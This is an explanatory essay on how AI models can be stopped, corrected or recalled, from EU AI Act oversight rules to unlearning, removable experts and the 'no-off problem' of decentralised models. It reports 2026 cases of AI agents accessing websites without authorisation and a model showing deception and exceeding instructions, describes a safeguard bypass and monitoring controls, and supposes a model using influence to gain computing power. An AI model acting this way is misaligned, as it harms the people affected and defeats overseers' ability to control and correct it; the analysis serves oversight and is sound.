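Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build the controls into the system or tell the deployer (the organisation using it) which ones to set up. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger measures.

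As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

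For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 covers the copy of the system that the overseer is using. A doctor who stops using a faulty tumour model protects their own patients, but other hospitals may keep using it. Article 20 goes further and requires the provider of a faulty high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform deployers. A provider can do this only if it knows who has copies. Neither article will apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

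### One fault in four arrangements

Suppose a language model sometimes gives the adult dose when parents ask about a children's painkiller. Someone has to notice the fault, and someone with authority has to decide what to do. Someone then has to change the model or its safeguards, deliver the change to every copy in use, and confirm that it arrived.

| Step | One company's servers | Federated model on phones or in hospitals | Openly released model | Model split among participants |
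|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company has complaints and usage records | Each site sees its own cases, so the coordinator relies on reports | Anyone may notice, but need not tell the developer | Users may notice; a participant holding one part sees only intermediate numbers |
| Decide | The company, or a government with power over it | The coordinator, or the partners under their contract | Each user, for its own copy | The participants, under the network's rules |
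| Change | Retrain, add a filter or restore an earlier version | Restore an earlier version, or train again with the sites' help | The developer publishes a corrected version | Participants install new weights for the affected parts |
| Deliver | Replace the model on the servers | Send an update to phones; each hospital installs its own | Users download the new version if they want it | Reach the holders of every affected part |
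| Confirm | Test the live service | Phones report their version; hospitals report back | Not possible for private copies | Test answers from the network, though another group may still run the old version |

Delivering a correction can take much longer than making it. If ten million phones hold the model and 95% of them install the correction within a month, 500,000 phones still give the wrong dose. A hospital may also want to test the new version on its own patients' records before installing it, which is sensible but prolongs the use of the old one.

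Changing versions is harder with a split model, because each part learned to work with the numbers its neighbours produce. A mixture of old and new parts may work worse than either version, so the participants have to switch at about the same time.

### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that tests had found what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had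 accessed government websites without authorisation.

A model was easiest to stop at this point because no customer had it. In a run like Covenant-72B's, every participant would already have held the weights, so anyone who decided to shelve the model could have done little more than ask the others not to use it.

The other case involved models already in use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

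Researchers at Amazon had noticed the fault, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

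Together, the five steps took 19 days. Anthropic describes a repair to the screening around the model rather than to its weights. This kind of repair works because every request passes through systems the company controls. Someone running an openly released model could leave out the screening classifier.

### How central control can fail

The same order shows how much can depend on one decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and said that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In later tests, the company found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

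A company has an obvious interest in playing down a fault in its own product. But the complaint about procedure does not depend on how serious the fault was, because a customer in another country lost access without being given reasons or a way to appeal. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models if a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

Central control can also fail because nobody notices the problem. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It then paused new training for two weeks, increased its monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly. Under a later system, OpenAI halts a suspicious process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation the monitored work needs, according to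 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Stopping the process if nobody answers is a good default for a dangerous system. It still relies on the company to make the alarm sensitive enough and to leave it on when a delay is expensive.

### Why deleting data does not delete its effect

Sometimes the problem is one contribution rather than the whole model. A hospital may leave a federation, a court may find that a dataset was unlawful, or the partners may discover that a member planted a backdoor. Deleting the hospital's records does not change the model, because training on them has already shaped the weights.

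In the earlier federated averaging example, three hospitals' values for one weight averaged 0.44. Without the smallest hospital, the average would have been about 0.47. If that hospital withdraws straight after the round, the coordinator can recalculate the average from saved updates. But once another round has begun, the other two hospitals have trained from 0.44 instead of 0.47, so their updates also reflect the hospital that left. Subtracting the departed hospital's updates does not remove this indirect influence, which becomes harder to separate out with every round.

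The certain remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the data was used and retrain without it. If a hospital had taken part in the brain-tumour project from the beginning, this would mean repeating the whole federated run with the other 48 training sites, some of which might have left or deleted their records by then.

Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of particular data from a model with less computation than full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact version in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The developer divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose group contained it, starting from a checkpoint saved before that model used the record. On a dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than retraining everything, and on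 images of house numbers it was 2.45 times faster. On a harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell slightly.

*FedEraser* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to federated learning. The coordinator stores each participant's updates and uses them, with a little new training, to reconstruct roughly what the model would have been without one participant. The researchers reported that this was four times as fast as full retraining. However, the coordinator must see individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

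Most unlearning methods for large language models instead adjust the finished weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving its performance on other text. These methods need little computation, but they often suppress knowledge without erasing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to run models on cheaper machines, raised that figure to 83%.

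In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a similar weakness. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then tested them on other targeted facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

Suppression may be good enough for a model on a company's servers, where customers can't compress or retrain the weights. It offers much less protection once the weights are public or every hospital has a copy. It may also fail to satisfy a regulator who has ordered the removal of someone's data.

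### FlexOlmo and removable parts

A developer can make withdrawal much easier by keeping contributions separate from the start. FlexOlmo, a language model the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) presented in 2025, does this with a mixture of experts. This type of model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each piece of text.

Every data owner starts from the same public model and trains a new expert on its own data. The public part stays fixed so that experts trained separately will still work together. The owner then hands over the expert but not the data, and Ai2 combines the experts without training them jointly. If an owner withdraws, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its entry in the router, and the model needs no further training.

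Ai2 tested the design with seven datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, code and mathematics. The largest version had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for any piece of text. Adding the separately trained experts improved average results on 31 tasks by 41% compared with a model trained only on the public data. The design also beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by 10.1%. When Ai2 removed the news expert, performance fell on news tasks but changed little on others.

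Removing an expert gives a stronger assurance than adjusting the weights afterwards, because the remaining experts never trained on the withdrawn data. It would also help with a fault that came from one expert, since the operator would know whose data was behind it. But an expert can reveal some of its training text (Ai2's own attack had a success rate of 0.7%), and the data's owner has to trust the operator to delete the expert. If the operator has already published the full model, other people's copies still contain it.

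### The no-off problem

An operator can remove one expert from FlexOlmo because it holds the whole model. If participants hold different parts and no operator can give them orders, the model may be harder to stop than a company's service. Alexander Long of Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet, calls this the "no-off problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024).

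Suppose a model has ten parts, and five participants hold a copy of each, making 50 participants in all. The model runs as long as at least one copy of every part is online. After an appeal to shut it down, each participant leaves with probability one half, independently of the others.

All five holders of a given part leave with probability (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so the part survives with probability 31/32. The model needs all ten parts:

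chance that the model still runs = (31/32)^10 ≈ 0.73

On average, half the participants have left, but the model still has about a 73% chance of running. The table shows how this chance changes with more copies or a more persuasive appeal.

| Chance that each participant leaves | Five holders per part | Ten holders per part |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 80% | 2% | 32% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.4% |

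The redundancy that protects the model from broken machines also makes it harder to shut down. The real odds of shutting it down could be worse than these, because remaining participants can copy their parts to newcomers. Long adds that a valuable model would give people a financial reason to stay and attract others to join. A model able to influence people might even use that influence to gain more computing power.

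Long also overstates the difficulty of stopping the model by writing that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. In the example, the model stops if the five holders of any one part leave, even if the other 45 stay. An authority that knew which participants held which part could concentrate on those five. Participants who rent from the same cloud company could also lose their machines at once.

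Long suggests that outsiders might be able to stop a training run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad updates until it failed. This would be expensive, and it would work only if the network could not reliably detect false work. Better checks against cheating would therefore remove this emergency option. Sabotaging the training would also not stop a model that was already finished.

### Does openness reduce the risk overall?

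Long considers the no-off problem the most serious long-term risk of this kind of training, but argues that spreading control would make advanced AI safer on balance. Long's proposal, "protocol learning", would reward participants with partial ownership of the model. They would receive credentials in proportion to the computing power they contributed. Using the model would require credentials, and nobody could extract a complete copy.

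Long expects several benefits. The training data and methods would be public, so people could look for dangerous behaviour that a company might miss or conceal. Companies and countries would have less reason to race one another if cooperation produced better models. Smaller countries could own part of a model instead of only renting access. Any change would need the network's agreement, so nobody could remove the safeguards, as people can with openly released weights.

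Some of these benefits are more convincing than others. Public data makes a model easier to investigate, but Long goes too far in claiming that it would remove all risk of poisoned models. A participant can plant a backdoor through its updates, which a list of datasets would not reveal. The argument about racing assumes that networks will gather more computing power than any company, but they are currently far behind. Nobody has yet proven, either, that a network can keep anyone from assembling the full model. Long left the technical details to later work, and Pluralis saved the checkpoints in its own run.

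Kryś and colleagues are more worried about shutdown, because a network that shared out the work of running a model would not need the large clusters where authorities could otherwise intervene. They consider the problem worse for AI agents, which can act without waiting for a user. They note that people working on decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

The disagreement is about whether fewer faults would make up for being less able to stop them. If openness halved the chance of a serious fault but made the harm last ten times as long, the expected harm would be five times as great. If openness cut the chance to a twentieth, with the same increase in duration, the expected harm would halve. Long estimates neither number, so the conclusion that overall risk falls is a judgement. The argument is much stronger for models that can do little damage. Kryś and colleagues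 accept that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the best ones and society develops good enough defences.

No large training system appears to be fully decentralised yet. Long listed five requirements for such a system: it must work over ordinary connections, split models too large for one machine, let participants come and go, withstand malicious participants without a master computer, and accept different kinds of machines. No system met all five in December 2024. Covenant-72B, in 2026, let participants come and go, but each had to hold the whole model on powerful hardware, and the system relied on a validator and a project team. The Pluralis run split the model but depended on services that Pluralis hosted.

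Running a finished model without a central cluster is somewhat closer to being practical. Long cites Petals, a volunteer system in which each participant holds part of a model. It ran a model with 70 billion weights at up to six tokens a second, which is slow but usable for a chat. Petals was not designed to resist a shutdown, and its users could download the weights and run them elsewhere.

### Ways to keep an off switch

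Participants can agree on stopping rules before training begins. A hospital federation's contract could let any member call for a pause. Every site would then have to switch the model off within 24 hours and confirm that it had done so, and restarting would require a majority vote. An open network could write similar rules into its software, so that it stopped paying participants to run a version that had failed a safety test. But whoever runs the test and reports the result gains one of the control points that can be used against rivals.

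Voting avoids giving one party the power to stop a deployed model, but it can be slow, and the voters may profit from the model. If 50 participants need a two-thirds majority to stop it, 17 who want to keep earning from it can block the decision. A lower threshold would make it easier for a few disruptive participants to interrupt a useful service. One compromise is to let a small group order a short pause and require a majority to extend it.

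Permissions that expire work the opposite way, because the model stops unless someone acts. If the credentials in Long's design lasted 24 hours, for example, refusing to renew them would shut the model down within a day, without anyone needing to find the participants' machines. Several organisations could share the power to renew, so that no single one could turn the model off for its own reasons. Expiry works only if participants cannot run the model without valid credentials. Anyone who holds the full weights can remove the check, so expiring permissions would have done little to stop Covenant-72B.

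For openly released models, the most realistic control is at the point of use. A cloud company can stop hosting a dangerous version, an app store can remove products built on it, and a hospital can forbid its staff to use it. These measures narrow what Hu and Rong call the incapacitation gap, because they do not depend on the developer being able to recall the model. They would not stop someone from running the model privately, but they could protect most of the parents asking about a painkiller.

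American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Such a law would be easiest to apply to a company that runs its own model. If many parties hold the model, the law would have to specify which of them must act, how quickly, and how they must prove that they have.
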